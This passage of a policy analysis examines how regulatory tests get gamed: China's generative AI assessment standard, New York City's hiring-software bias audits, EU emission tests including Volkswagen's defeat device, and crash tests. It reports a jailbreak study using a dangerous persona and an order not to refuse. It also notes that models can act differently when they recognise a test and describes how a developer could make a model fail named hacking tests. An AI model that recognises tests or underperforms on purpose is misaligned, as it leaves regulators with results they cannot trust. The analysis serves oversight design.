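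## Laws that set a pass mark: China's generative AI standard and New York City's bias audits

The first technical standards for the EU AI Act leave each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. For chatbots and other generative AI services, China requires at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to be free of 31 listed types of risk. New York City makes employers measure bias in hiring software with a fixed formula but does not set a result the software must reach.

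### How China's test works

China's 2023 Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services require a provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilize people to register its model with regulators and pass a security assessment before release (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The provider must show, among other things, that the model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination and respects individual rights.

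The technical standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, turns these words into a test. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a full translation, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The criterion is the "qualified rate", the share of sampled answers that contain none of the 31 types of risk.

| Group of risks | Types | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
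|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, terrorism, pornography | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, gender or health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copying protected works, revealing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Wrong or useless medical information | 20 |

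Under Appendix B, the assessor builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers every language and medium the service supports, and updates it at least once a month. The assessor also writes the criteria for recognizing each risk in an answer. People then grade the model's answers to at least 1,000 randomly chosen questions, and software grades at least 1,000 more. To pass, the model must score at least 90% in both gradings.

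A model that refused every question would score 100%, so the appendix adds a second test. It uses two more banks of at least 500 questions each, one of questions the model should refuse and one of questions it should answer. The second bank covers subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnicity and gender. In samples of at least 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first bank and no more than 5% of those from the second.

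GB/T 45654 also defines model-generated content as the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a provider cannot improve its score by filtering that output before grading.

### Who writes the questions

The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended technical standard, which providers do not have to follow. But the assessment before release, which GB/T 45654 was written to support, is compulsory, and providers that do not follow the standard still have to satisfy the regulator.

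The 90% pass mark appears in the main text, but the rules on question banks and samples are in an appendix labelled "for reference", so the pass mark is more binding than those rules. When a provider assesses its own model, it also writes the questions and the grading criteria.

Regulators and outside evaluators can use the same document when they test a service themselves. They need not use the provider's questions, so a model that passed on easy ones could fail an official test. However, the document does not require regulators to run such a test, nor does it specify which questions they would ask.

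About 40 organizations helped draft GB/T 45654, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and state research institutes. The companies had a say in a pass mark that their own models must reach. Even so, CSET notes that the final version adds much detail to an earlier draft. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese developers compete so fiercely.

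### How the choice of questions changes the score

Suppose a model gives an unacceptable answer to 30% of hard questions, such as those that hide a forbidden request inside a story, and to 4% of easy ones. If h is the share of hard questions in the bank, the expected failure rate is

0.30h + 0.04(1 − h) = 0.04 + 0.26h.

The model meets the 90% pass mark if its failure rate is no more than 0.10, so h, the share of hard questions, can be at most 0.06 / 0.26, or about 23%. In a bank of 2,000 questions, that allows up to 461 hard ones. The same model would score 83% and fail if half the questions were hard, but would score 93.4% and pass if only a tenth were.

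The minimums in the appendix do little to prevent this, because they set how many questions must cover each risk, not how difficult those questions must be. They also account for only 1,130 of the 2,000 questions (50 for each of 17 risks and 20 for each of the other 14). The provider can assign the remaining 870 to any of the 31 risks, including those its model handles best.

Chance matters less than the choice of questions. For a model whose true rate is 90%, the standard error in a sample of 1,000 is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, so about 95% of samples from a large bank would give a score between 88% and 92%. The range is narrower for a bank of only 2,000 questions, because the sample covers half of them. A model with a true rate of 89% has about a one-in-six chance of reaching 90% on one large-bank sample, and about a 3% chance of doing so on both required samples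 if their errors are independent.

The pass mark also applies to the total score, not to each risk. Fifty questions on one type of risk are 2.5% of a 2,000-question bank, so a model could fail every question on four types, such as terrorism and ethnic hatred, and still reach 90% if it made no other mistakes. The essay-marking system in the EU example had the same problem.

### Outside tests of the Chinese rules

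Cui, Fang and colleagues (2026) at Tongji University in Shanghai tested 20 models against these content rules in *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China's AI-Generated Content Regulations*. They wrote 203 of their 2,303 questions, on China's constitution, and took the rest from a public set by Fudan University and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which both helped draft GB/T 45654.

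Five of the 11 foreign models met the threshold. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 answered 98.3% of the questions acceptably, slightly more than Alibaba's Qwen3 (98.0%), while Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 84.2%. Some Chinese models also missed the threshold, including a small DeepSeek model (86.4%) and the older Yi-34B (73.2%). All of these models are now at least a generation old. The gap between Chinese and foreign models was widest on ideological questions and narrowest on commercial ones.

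Foreign developers had little reason to train their models for Chinese law, so the 90% pass mark does not seem very demanding when the questions are plain. To test the models with harder questions, Cui and colleagues first told them to adopt a dangerous persona, and then also ordered them not to refuse.

| Acceptable answers | Plain question | With dangerous persona | With persona and order not to refuse |
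|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models | 97.0% | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| Foreign models | 88.6% | 75.4% | 61.4% |
| All models | 92.8% | 87.1% | 76.0% |

The average therefore dropped from a pass to a clear fail, even though the subject stayed the same. The Chinese models stayed just above 90%, which suggests that their safety training taught them more than how to recognize familiar questions. But the public questions have been available since 2024, and GB/T 45654 suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve a model and then testing it again. Some developers may have trained on questions very similar to those in this study.

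Grading also affects the result. Cui and colleagues compared their AI judges with a majority vote of three legal experts on 249 answers. A single AI judge without expert feedback caught only 59% of the unacceptable answers, while a panel of three judges with that feedback caught 95.5%. At the single judge's error rates, a model that gave unacceptable answers to 13% of questions would appear to do so on just under 10%, and would pass. The experts agreed with one another only moderately well, so careful human graders could also put a borderline model on either side of the pass mark.

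A high score under GB/T 45654 would reveal little about the hacking ability in the earlier cyberattack example. According to Zhang and colleagues, China's current rules mainly address harmful content and security, not catastrophic risk. They describe a separate evaluation in November 2025, when a government-affiliated institute examined 15 code-writing models and rated two as high risk. The institute was concerned partly with how often people without professional skills could obtain complete attack code, for which GB/T 45654 has no pass mark. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks, and cite the standard's numerical thresholds as evidence that China is willing to set such limits.

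### A compulsory technical standard for AI agents

An AI agent can cause harm without writing a forbidden sentence, for example by deleting files or changing who has access to them. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) therefore scored agents on the files they left behind instead of their replies. They found that 44.4% of attempts to lead agents into unsafe changes succeeded.

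China is preparing a mandatory safety standard for AI agents. *全球首部智能体安全强制性国家标准正式立项* (宜, 2026), an article carried by the state news agency Xinhua in July 2026, reports that the national standards authority has formally approved the project. The standard will cover agents offered to the public and address risks such as leaked information, misused tools and actions that depart from the user's intent. The drafters aim to turn broad safety limits into testable requirements that can serve as a legal basis for supervision and market access.

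The state-owned telecom company China Mobile is one of three organizations leading the work, so industry is again helping to write the rules. The other two, the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency centre, also worked on GB/T 45654.

The project follows guidelines that three government bodies issued on May 8. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI agent governance amid emerging security risks* links them to security flaws in open-source agents, including 111 in OpenClaw that a national database recorded over two weeks in April. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that sectors such as healthcare and public safety will be subject to mandatory technical standards, government filing and product recalls, while low-risk sectors will regulate themselves.

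### New York City's formula for bias

New York City Council passed *Local Law No. 144 of 2021* (2021), the city's law on hiring software, in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. An employer may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

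The criterion is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Auditors calculate it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median.

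As a rule of thumb, federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 complies with the city's law if it publishes the result and gives the required notices, although it may still face a claim under other discrimination laws.

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers the 116 audits the researchers could find from the law's first 16 months. At least one ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of these audits. The researchers, some of whom work for the American Civil Liberties Union, also found several ways the published ratios could mislead.

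Auditors can choose the data. They may pool records from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that covers few or none of its own applicants. If there is too little historical data, they may use "test data" instead, and 16% of the audit reports did. Some of this test data could not have revealed bias. In one kind of audit, a computer generated the applicants' scores at random, which pushes every ratio towards 1 whatever the tool does.

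Missing data can hide a low ratio. Suppose a tool selects 45 of the 100 applicants known to belong to group A, and 50% of the most-selected group. The reported ratio for group A is 0.9. If another 50 applicants did not state their group and all belonged to group A, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere from 30% to about 63%, depending on how many of them the tool selected. Its ratio could then be anywhere from 0.6 to about 1.27. In 83% of the audits, group information was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues used this method to calculate that, in the extreme case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The share fell to 28% when they assumed that the applicants with missing data resembled the others.

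Auditors also interpreted the formula differently. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest selection rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups to compare, partly because they are allowed to leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In a hypothetical case, a tool selects 60% of a very small group, 50% of a second group and 45% of a third. The third group's ratio is 0.75 if the auditor includes the small group and 0.9 if the auditor leaves it out.

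For tools that give scores, the median may also be the wrong cutoff for comparing groups. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups could have equal shares above the median, for a ratio of 1, but different interview rates. If 13% of one group and 7% of the other reach the top tenth, the ratio of their interview rates is 0.54.

### Employers decide whether the law applies

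An employer can avoid these requirements because the city's law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions, including those of a person. Two companies can therefore use the same software to rank applicants, and only one may need an audit. A company that counts the ranking as 40% of its decision and an interview as 60% is outside the law.

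In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each, as a determined job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports, including two that employers supplied later, and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had published an audit.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that theirs are not covered. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The researchers call this "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the law required one.

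Employers also have a reason to keep bad results private. Wright and colleagues calculate that the city's fines are at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help applicants win a discrimination case that costs the employer more. Only nine of the 386 ratios in the reports they found were below 0.8. In a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market have ratios below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. These findings are consistent with employers publishing selectively, but do not prove it.

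The nine low ratios are compatible with the 53% that Gerchick and colleagues later found in a larger collection. The reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each, so a small share of low ratios can affect many audits.

### The Comptroller's audit

New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law mainly by responding to complaints. It testified to the city council that it had not received many, and described its approach as "education-first". But applicants who don't know that software rejected them are unlikely to complain.

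In December 2025, New York's State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called the city's enforcement of the bias audit law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the test calls about hiring tools that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. It also reports that the department found one problem when it reviewed the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same material. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which might have helped it spot more of them.

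The department agreed to most of the recommendations, including interviewing employers and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate. Investigators could then learn how much weight an employer gives to a score, which they cannot learn from a website. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how these tools affect employees. In August 2026, the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still presented the Comptroller's findings as the main news about Local Law 144.

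### What the numbers settled

| | China's GB/T 45654 | New York City's Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Share of answers free of 31 types of risk | Impact ratio by sex and race |
| Questions or data | The assessor writes the questions, with minimum numbers by subject | The audit can use the employer's records, pooled records or, if these are too few, test data |
| Pass mark | 90% | None |
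| Main way to avoid a bad result | Ask easier questions | Decide that the law does not apply |

China's fixed 90% pass mark prevents a provider from lowering the mark after a bad result, as a company under California's SB 53 may do by rewriting its framework, but the provider can still make 90% easier to reach. Regulators could prevent much of this by choosing the questions themselves or by requiring 90% for each type of risk. Requiring 90% for each type would need larger samples, because with 50 questions on a risk, a model with a true pass rate of 90% would score below the mark about 38% of the time on that risk alone.

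A pass mark of 0.8 in New York would ban some tools that employers can now use legally. It would also give those employers a stronger reason to claim that their tools are not covered, so it would achieve little unless someone else decided which tools are covered. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit their audits to a public register run by the enforcement agency. This would make audits easier to find and harder to replace unnoticed, but the register would still omit any tool that an employer had decided did not need an audit.

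## Laws that prescribe the test itself: car emissions and crash tests

China's GB/T 45654 fixes a pass mark but lets providers write the questions. European law on car emissions also prescribed the test itself, a laboratory procedure that set the car's speed at every moment. Carmakers could not choose an easier test, but they could design and prepare their cars to do well in this one. Between 2001 and 2017, official emissions fell by 30%, while emissions on the road fell by only about 10%.

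### The old European driving cycle

Until 2017, new cars in the European Union went through a test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car stood on a pair of rollers in a laboratory, and a driver followed a set pattern of speeds. According to Vauxhall's *How does the NEDC work?*, the first 13 minutes imitated stop-and-go city traffic and the rest a trip out of town at up to 120 km/h. Because every car followed the same pattern in the same conditions, buyers and regulators could compare the results.

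In 2009 the EU set a target of 130 grams of carbon dioxide (CO2) per kilometer for the average new car, to be met by 2015, with penalties for carmakers whose cars emitted too much. The law fixed the criterion, the test and the pass mark. It also required an outside testing organization, rather than the carmaker, to take the official measurement.

But the procedure had tolerances. Rollers do not slow a car the way air and asphalt do, so the laboratory sets their resistance for each model using a coast-down test, in which a driver brings the car up to speed on a track, lets it roll in neutral and records how quickly it slows. A car that rolls further is tested in the laboratory at a lower resistance and burns less fuel. The rules allowed some latitude in the choice of tires, their pressure and tread depth, and how the brakes were adjusted. The European Environment Agency's *Explaining road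 transport emissions* (2016) cites an estimate that using all the latitude in the coast-down test lowered the CO2 result by about 4.5%.

*Common ways carmakers manipulate tests for CO2 emissions and fuel economy*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, lists other methods, such as disconnecting the alternator so the engine does not charge the battery, and pushing the brake pads back so they cannot rub. The group told BBC News, in *'Carmakers manipulate emissions tests'*, that it had no evidence of carmakers breaking formal rules, and that the rules were so lax that carmakers did not need to break them.

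One tolerance applied to the result itself. Under UNECE's *Regulation No 101* (2012), the United Nations rules for the test, the carmaker declared a CO2 figure, which became official unless the measured value was more than 4% higher. If a carmaker declared 125 g/km and the laboratory measured 130, exactly 4% more, the official figure was 125. If the laboratory measured 131, it tested the same car again, and 125 still stood if the two results averaged no more than 130. The average of the measurements replaced the declared figure only after a third test. The worst outcome for a carmaker that declared too low a figure was therefore to get the one the laboratory had measured.

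### The gap between the laboratory and the road

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, has tracked the results since 2012. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared official CO2 figures with the actual fuel use of about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries, including company fuel cards, magazine road tests and websites where drivers log their fuel. They calculated the gap as

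gap = (emissions on the road − official emissions) / official emissions.

The average gap was about 8% for cars from 2001 and 39% for cars from 2017, but it stopped growing after 2015. An estimate of average emissions across the EU, based on data from the largest of the German websites, gives slightly lower gaps.

| Year | Official average (g/km) | Estimated average on the road (g/km) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
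| 2001 | 170 | 182 | 7% |
| 2005 | 163 | 182 | 12% |
| 2009 | 146 | 172 | 18% |
| 2013 | 127 | 166 | 31% |
| 2017 | 119 | 163 | 37% |

Carmakers met the 2015 target of 130 g/km two years early in official tests, but the average new car of 2017 still emitted well over that on the road.

A gap can arise without anyone gaming the test, because people drive faster than the laboratory procedure requires and use air conditioning, which stays off during the test. If these were the only causes, the gap should have stayed roughly constant. Tietge and colleagues found that changes in driving could not explain its growth, and that new equipment explained only a smaller part. The gap tended to jump when a carmaker redesigned a model, which is when engineers can tune the car for the test. In studies they cite, tolerances in the laboratory procedure account for more than half of the gap, and the resistance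 settings for more than a third.

The settings offer the most direct evidence, because an outsider can repeat the coast-down test. The Dutch research organization TNO did so with several models. Its *Road load determination passenger cars* reports that resistance was 19% higher than the approved values for cars built to the EU's Euro 4 pollution limits, and 37% higher for those built to the later Euro 5 and Euro 6 limits. TNO calculated that the growth of this gap alone lowered official CO2 emissions by about 11%. The prescribed test was the same, but a newer car with an official figure of 130 g/km would have been rated at about 146 g/km under the earlier practice.

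Reynaert and Sallee (2021), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, studied how much of the improvement was real. In their summary for the Cato Institute, they put the average gap for 2014 models above 50%, higher than the ICCT's average for any year. They conclude that about 65% of the gains in fuel economy since the EU introduced its policy appeared only in laboratory tests, and they interpret the growing gap as gaming. At $40 per ton of CO2, the missing reductions were worth $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, which implies about 30 million tons a year.

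Their simulations suggest that car buyers benefited overall. Buyers paid more for fuel than the official figures had led them to expect, but gaming the test cost carmakers less than better engineering, and they passed on enough of the savings in lower prices to make up for it. The harm fell on everyone affected by the extra emissions. Customers may therefore put little pressure on a company to stop building to a test that protects other people.

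### Software that recognized the test

In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognized the official test. The software ran the pollution controls in full during the test and cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software. American and European law both banned such devices, with some exceptions.

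A laboratory could have repeated the official test any number of times and got a good result each time. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, had noticed the discrepancy because they drove the cars on ordinary roads with portable measuring equipment. AI models can also behave differently when they recognize a test.

### A new cycle and checks on the road

In September 2017, the EU began replacing the old laboratory cycle with the Worldwide Harmonized Light Vehicles Test Procedure. The new procedure has more varied driving and tighter control of tire pressure, vehicle mass and temperature, according to UC Davis' *Metrics & measurement methods*. EU rules published on EUR-Lex also call for a method to remove the effect of certain tolerances from the result, because carmakers should not exploit them.

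The EU added a road test for nitrogen oxides, which became compulsory for most new cars in September 2019. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) explains that the test was added because emissions on the road substantially exceeded the laboratory results, especially for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars. According to the European Commission, national authorities must now also check official CO2 figures by testing cars already in use, and since 2021 every new car has had to carry a meter that records its fuel use.

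The new cycle closed most of the CO2 gap at first. *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) compares the two cycles using data from one German website. For cars registered in 2018, the gap was about 30% against the old cycle's figures and about 8% against the new ones. The gap shrank because the measurement was more realistic, which did not require the cars to become cleaner.

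The gap then began to widen again, and in the same website's data it was about 12% for cars from 2023. The fuel meters, which cover nearly 8 million cars and include more company cars, show a larger gap, which grew from 18% in 2021 to 19% in 2023. Both figures exclude plug-in hybrids, which can run on fuel or on a battery charged from the mains. Their gap grew from 265% to 401%, so the average plug-in hybrid from 2023 emitted about five times its official figure.

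Much of the plug-in gap comes from an assumption in the official calculation about how often people drive on electricity. In an invented example, a car emits 150 g/km on gasoline and nothing on its battery. If the rules assume that drivers use the battery for 80% of their distance, the official figure is

0.2 × 150 = 30 g/km.

If drivers actually use it for 30%, the car emits 0.7 × 150 = 105 g/km, which makes the gap 250%. A carmaker can benefit simply by selling more plug-in hybrids, without adjusting anything in the laboratory, because each one lowers the carmaker's official average by more than it lowers real emissions.

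Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions from new cars, excluding fully electric ones, fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by 1%. The new cycle made the official level of emissions more accurate, but the official trend was still not a good guide to the trend on the road.

The EU revised the assumption for plug-in hybrids in 2025 and plans another correction for 2027, but electrive's *ICCT study finds high CO₂ emissions from modern plug-in hybrids* (2026) reports that a preliminary draft in the European Parliament would suspend future corrections. The ICCT wants to go further and lower a carmaker's CO₂ target whenever its gap grows. Like the output floor for banks, this would remove much of the benefit of a flattering measurement without requiring proof of intent. The Commission must assess such a mechanism by the end of 2026, and under current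 law the mechanism could not start before 2030.

### The untested side of the car

Crash tests provide a cleaner experiment because an evaluator can test the front corner of a car that engineers did not expect to be tested. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, crashes cars and publishes ratings from "good" to "poor". Carmakers may legally sell cars that rate badly, but good ratings help sales.

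In 2012 IIHS introduced the small overlap test, in which the outer quarter of a car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier at 40 mph, simulating a collision with a tree or utility pole. Such a crash misses the main structure that absorbs the impact. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating.

In IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016), engineers repeated the crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

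| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| Hyundai Tucson (2016) | Good | Good |
| Buick Encore (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Honda CR-V (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Mazda CX-5 (2015) | Good | Acceptable |
| Nissan Rogue (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Subaru Forester (2014) | Good | Marginal |
| Toyota RAV4 (2015) | Good | Poor |

In the RAV4, the barrier pushed the structure up to 13 inches further into the cabin on the passenger's side than on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Rogue, the difference was 10 inches. Only these two vehicles had sides that looked different once engineers removed the bumper covers. The Forester and the CX-5 also did substantially worse on the passenger's side, probably because the makers had used stronger or thicker metal only on the driver's side. Their two sides looked the same, so an inspector could not have seen the weakness.

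Some of the differences had innocent explanations. The supports for the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side, and ordinary variation between tests could explain the small differences in results for the CR-V and the Tucson. The manufacturers had not deceived anyone, either. IIHS had encouraged them to strengthen the driver's side first if that let them improve more vehicles quickly, since many cars carry only a driver.

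A second comparison makes it more likely that the test caused the difference. IIHS ran an older crash test, covering 40% of the car's width, on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the CR-V, and both did well. Countries that drive on the left already used a similar test on that side, so manufacturers selling worldwide had a reason to protect both sides. Nobody besides IIHS ran the small overlap test. Of these two types of crash, the RAV4's passenger side was weak only in the one that nobody had been testing on that side, though two vehicles are a small sample.

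IIHS began rating the passenger's side in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest 2018 award. The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) reports that none of the midsize cars in the first round had a poor or marginal structure on that side. In April 2018, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to FenderBender's *IIHS Rates Five Small SUVs Good* (2018). Two months later, six of eight midsize SUVs were good or acceptable, but FenderBender's *Crash Tests Reveal Range of Problems for Midsize SUVs* (2018) also describes a structural collapse and an airbag that did not deploy. These rounds covered different vehicles, so they do not measure how much any one model improved, but they suggest that many manufacturers could protect the passenger once a rating depended on it.

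IIHS has seen similar drops when it changed other tests. IIHS's *Most midsize SUVs perform well in new side test* reports that all 20 small SUVs in one group had good ratings in the original side-impact test, but only one earned a good rating in a tougher version. IIHS also reports that two of 15 small SUVs earned a good rating when it added a back-seat dummy to the 40% frontal test. Harder tests would lower scores even if nobody had designed cars for the old ones, so these results are weaker evidence than the passenger-side crashes, where only the side of the impact changed.

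### Announced and random tests

If manufacturers fix what they expect a regulator to test, whether the regulator should keep its tests secret depends on what compliance costs, as the economist Lazear (2006) showed in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*. Lazear compares the problem to speeding. If the police announce where they will be, drivers slow down there and speed elsewhere. If the police keep it secret, drivers may slow down everywhere, or they may decide that the chance of a fine is too small to matter and not slow down at all.

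Suppose a product has to be safe in ten conditions, each of which costs the manufacturer 10 to fix. The regulator can afford to test two, and imposes a penalty for each tested condition that the product fails. If the regulator picks the two at random, each condition has a 2 in 10 chance of being tested. With a penalty of 60, leaving a condition unfixed costs the manufacturer an expected

0.2 × 60 = 12,

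which is more than 10, so it fixes all ten. With a penalty of 40, the expected cost is 8, and it fixes none. If the regulator names the two conditions in advance, the manufacturer fixes those two at either penalty and ignores the other eight.

| Penalty per failure | Conditions fixed if tests are random | Conditions fixed if tests are announced |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 10 | 2 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 |

In general, with n conditions, m of them tested, a cost c to fix each one and a penalty P, random testing works only if

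P × m / n > c.

The penalty here has to exceed 50. If the regulator cannot raise it above 40, it could test three conditions instead of two, which raises the expected cost to 12 and makes all ten conditions worth fixing. If it can do neither, it does better to announce the two conditions that matter most.

The answer changes again if some conditions are cheaper to fix. Suppose six of the ten cost 5 each to fix and the other four cost 10 each. At a penalty of 40, random tests now get the six cheaper conditions fixed, while announced tests get only two fixed. But the four expensive conditions stay unfixed under random tests, and if one of them is the most dangerous, the regulator may still prefer to announce that it will test that one. This fits Lazear's conclusion that incentives need to be concentrated where compliance is expensive.

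IIHS announced which of a car's two sides it would hit in the small overlap test. If it had chosen the side at random for each model, manufacturers would have strengthened both sides only if a good rating was worth more than twice the cost of strengthening one. Testing both sides removed that problem but required a second crash.

An AI law that named the 80 hacking problems in the earlier example would work like the announced test. The developer could train the model to fail or refuse those 80 and leave its other hacking abilities intact. Drawing the problems at random from a much larger set would lead the developer to remove more of those abilities, but only if failing the test were expensive enough. California's SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, which might be less than the cost of retraining a model.

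Random selection also relies on the product behaving the same whether or not someone is testing it. Volkswagen's software would have defeated a random choice among ten laboratory conditions, as long as it could recognize each one as a laboratory test.

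## Exceptions: when the required test does not apply

A developer that cannot weaken a test may be able to show that the law does not require it. Employers in New York City do this when they decide that the bias audit law does not cover their hiring software. Legislators usually have good reasons for writing exceptions, and a developer that meets the conditions of one can legally skip the test, even if its model is dangerous. In AI laws, exceptions depend on the developer's size, who has access to the model, how much an update changes it, the kind of risk and, in the EU, the provider's own judgment.

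### Company size and computing power

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill by Representative Jay Obernolte for federal oversight of frontier models, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers would have to publish a framework only if, over the previous 36 months, they had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending would also need a licensed outside organization to judge whether its framework is adequate.

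A developer needs the outside assessment only if it reaches both the spending and revenue thresholds, so one that spent $20 billion and earned $4 billion would be exempt, however capable its model. In California, SB 53's main duties depend only on revenue, so a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing is exempt from them.

Both laws count the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a developer to avoid the requirements by splitting itself up. But the bill defines affiliates as companies linked "through an intermediary". Read literally, this excludes subsidiaries the developer owns directly, which may be a drafting mistake.

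Smaller developers would still have to publish a report with each new frontier model. But the report covers only risk assessments "conducted pursuant to the frontier AI framework at issue", so a developer that is not required to have a framework may have no assessments to report.

A developer can also stay below the computing threshold. Suppose it trains a large model for its own use, then uses 5 × 10^25 operations to train a smaller one on the large model's answers. The bill counts the computing for a model's original training and later modifications, but does not mention the computing that produced those answers. The smaller model might therefore fall outside the bill even if it has learned most of the large model's dangerous abilities.

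Better training methods have the same effect without any planning. If they each year halved the computing a model needs, one that takes 10^26 operations today would take 2.5 × 10^25 in two years and would no longer be covered. The bill lets the Commerce Department raise its thresholds but not lower them. The European Commission, by contrast, can place a model under the strictest rules even if its training used fewer than 10^25 operations.

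### Internal use and limited access

SB 53 and the federal bill require developers to publish test results when they "deploy" a new frontier model. The federal bill, closely following California's definition, defines this as making the model available "to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A company can therefore use its strongest model internally for years without publishing a test result, even though the model could escape the company's control or help employees do harm.

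Neither definition covers access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" the model. A company could let 50 business customers use a model and call the arrangement an evaluation. If someone discovered that the customers paid for the model and used it for ordinary work, the company would have trouble defending that description.

The bill, like SB 53, would still require large developers to send the government regular summaries of the risks from internal use. It also extends the outside assessment of the largest developers to internal use. In an emergency, the Secretary of Commerce could order any frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to stop using a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

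The bill treats confidential releases more strictly. A developer that gives a model to customers under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons may delay publishing the report of its test results, but must send the report to the government no later than the release.

### Small updates and public information

Under the bill, an updated model needs a new report only after a "substantial modification", defined as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that "necessitates for such model an assessment of catastrophic risk". The definition is partly circular, since a developer has to decide whether a change calls for an assessment before it knows whether the law requires a report on that assessment. It also focuses on deployment, so it may not cover extra training that makes the model better at hacking but leaves its features the same.

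Several small changcan add up to a large one. In the earlier example, the model solved four of 80 hacking problems and had to solve fewer than 10% to pass. If each update lets it solve one more problem, the fourth update brings it to eight, or 10%, and it no longer passes. A developer that compares each version only with the one before may never see a significant change. The Commerce Department would have to write criteria for substantial modifications within 180 days, and it could prevent this problem by requiring developers to compare each new version with the last one they fully tested.

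The EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment if a change alters the system's purpose, or if it affects compliance and was "not foreseen or planned" in the first assessment. This gives a provider a reason to describe its planned changes very broadly.

Other exceptions remove a risk from the legal definition. SB 53 and the federal bill exclude information that is "otherwise publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model. Without this exclusion, a developer might have to treat a model as dangerous for repeating information found in an encyclopedia.

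A model can assemble scattered public facts into a plan that nobody has published, and the bill does not settle whether to compare each fact or the whole answer with what is already public. Suppose a developer tests a model on 100 questions about chemical weapons and gets useful answers to 30. It then removes 24 of those 30 questions because each fact in the answers appears in some textbook. The model now gives useful answers to 6 of 76 questions, or 7.9%, and would pass under a 10% limit. A regulator could reply that the assembled plan is not public in a similar form.

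This exclusion would not help with the hacking problems, because it covers only information that a model provides, and a model that carries out a cyberattack by itself does more than provide information.

### Systems that providers judge not high-risk

In the EU, a provider can decide for itself that a system with a use listed in Annex III poses no significant risk and is therefore exempt under Article 6(3). Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, the exemption applies when the system meets any one of four conditions. The examples in the table are hypothetical uses in university admissions.

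| Condition in Article 6(3) | Example |
|---|---|
| "A narrow procedural task" | Sorting applications by course |
| Improving "a previously completed human activity" | Correcting the grammar in an examiner's comments |
| Detecting departures from earlier decisions, without replacing human judgment | Flagging an examiner who has become much stricter |
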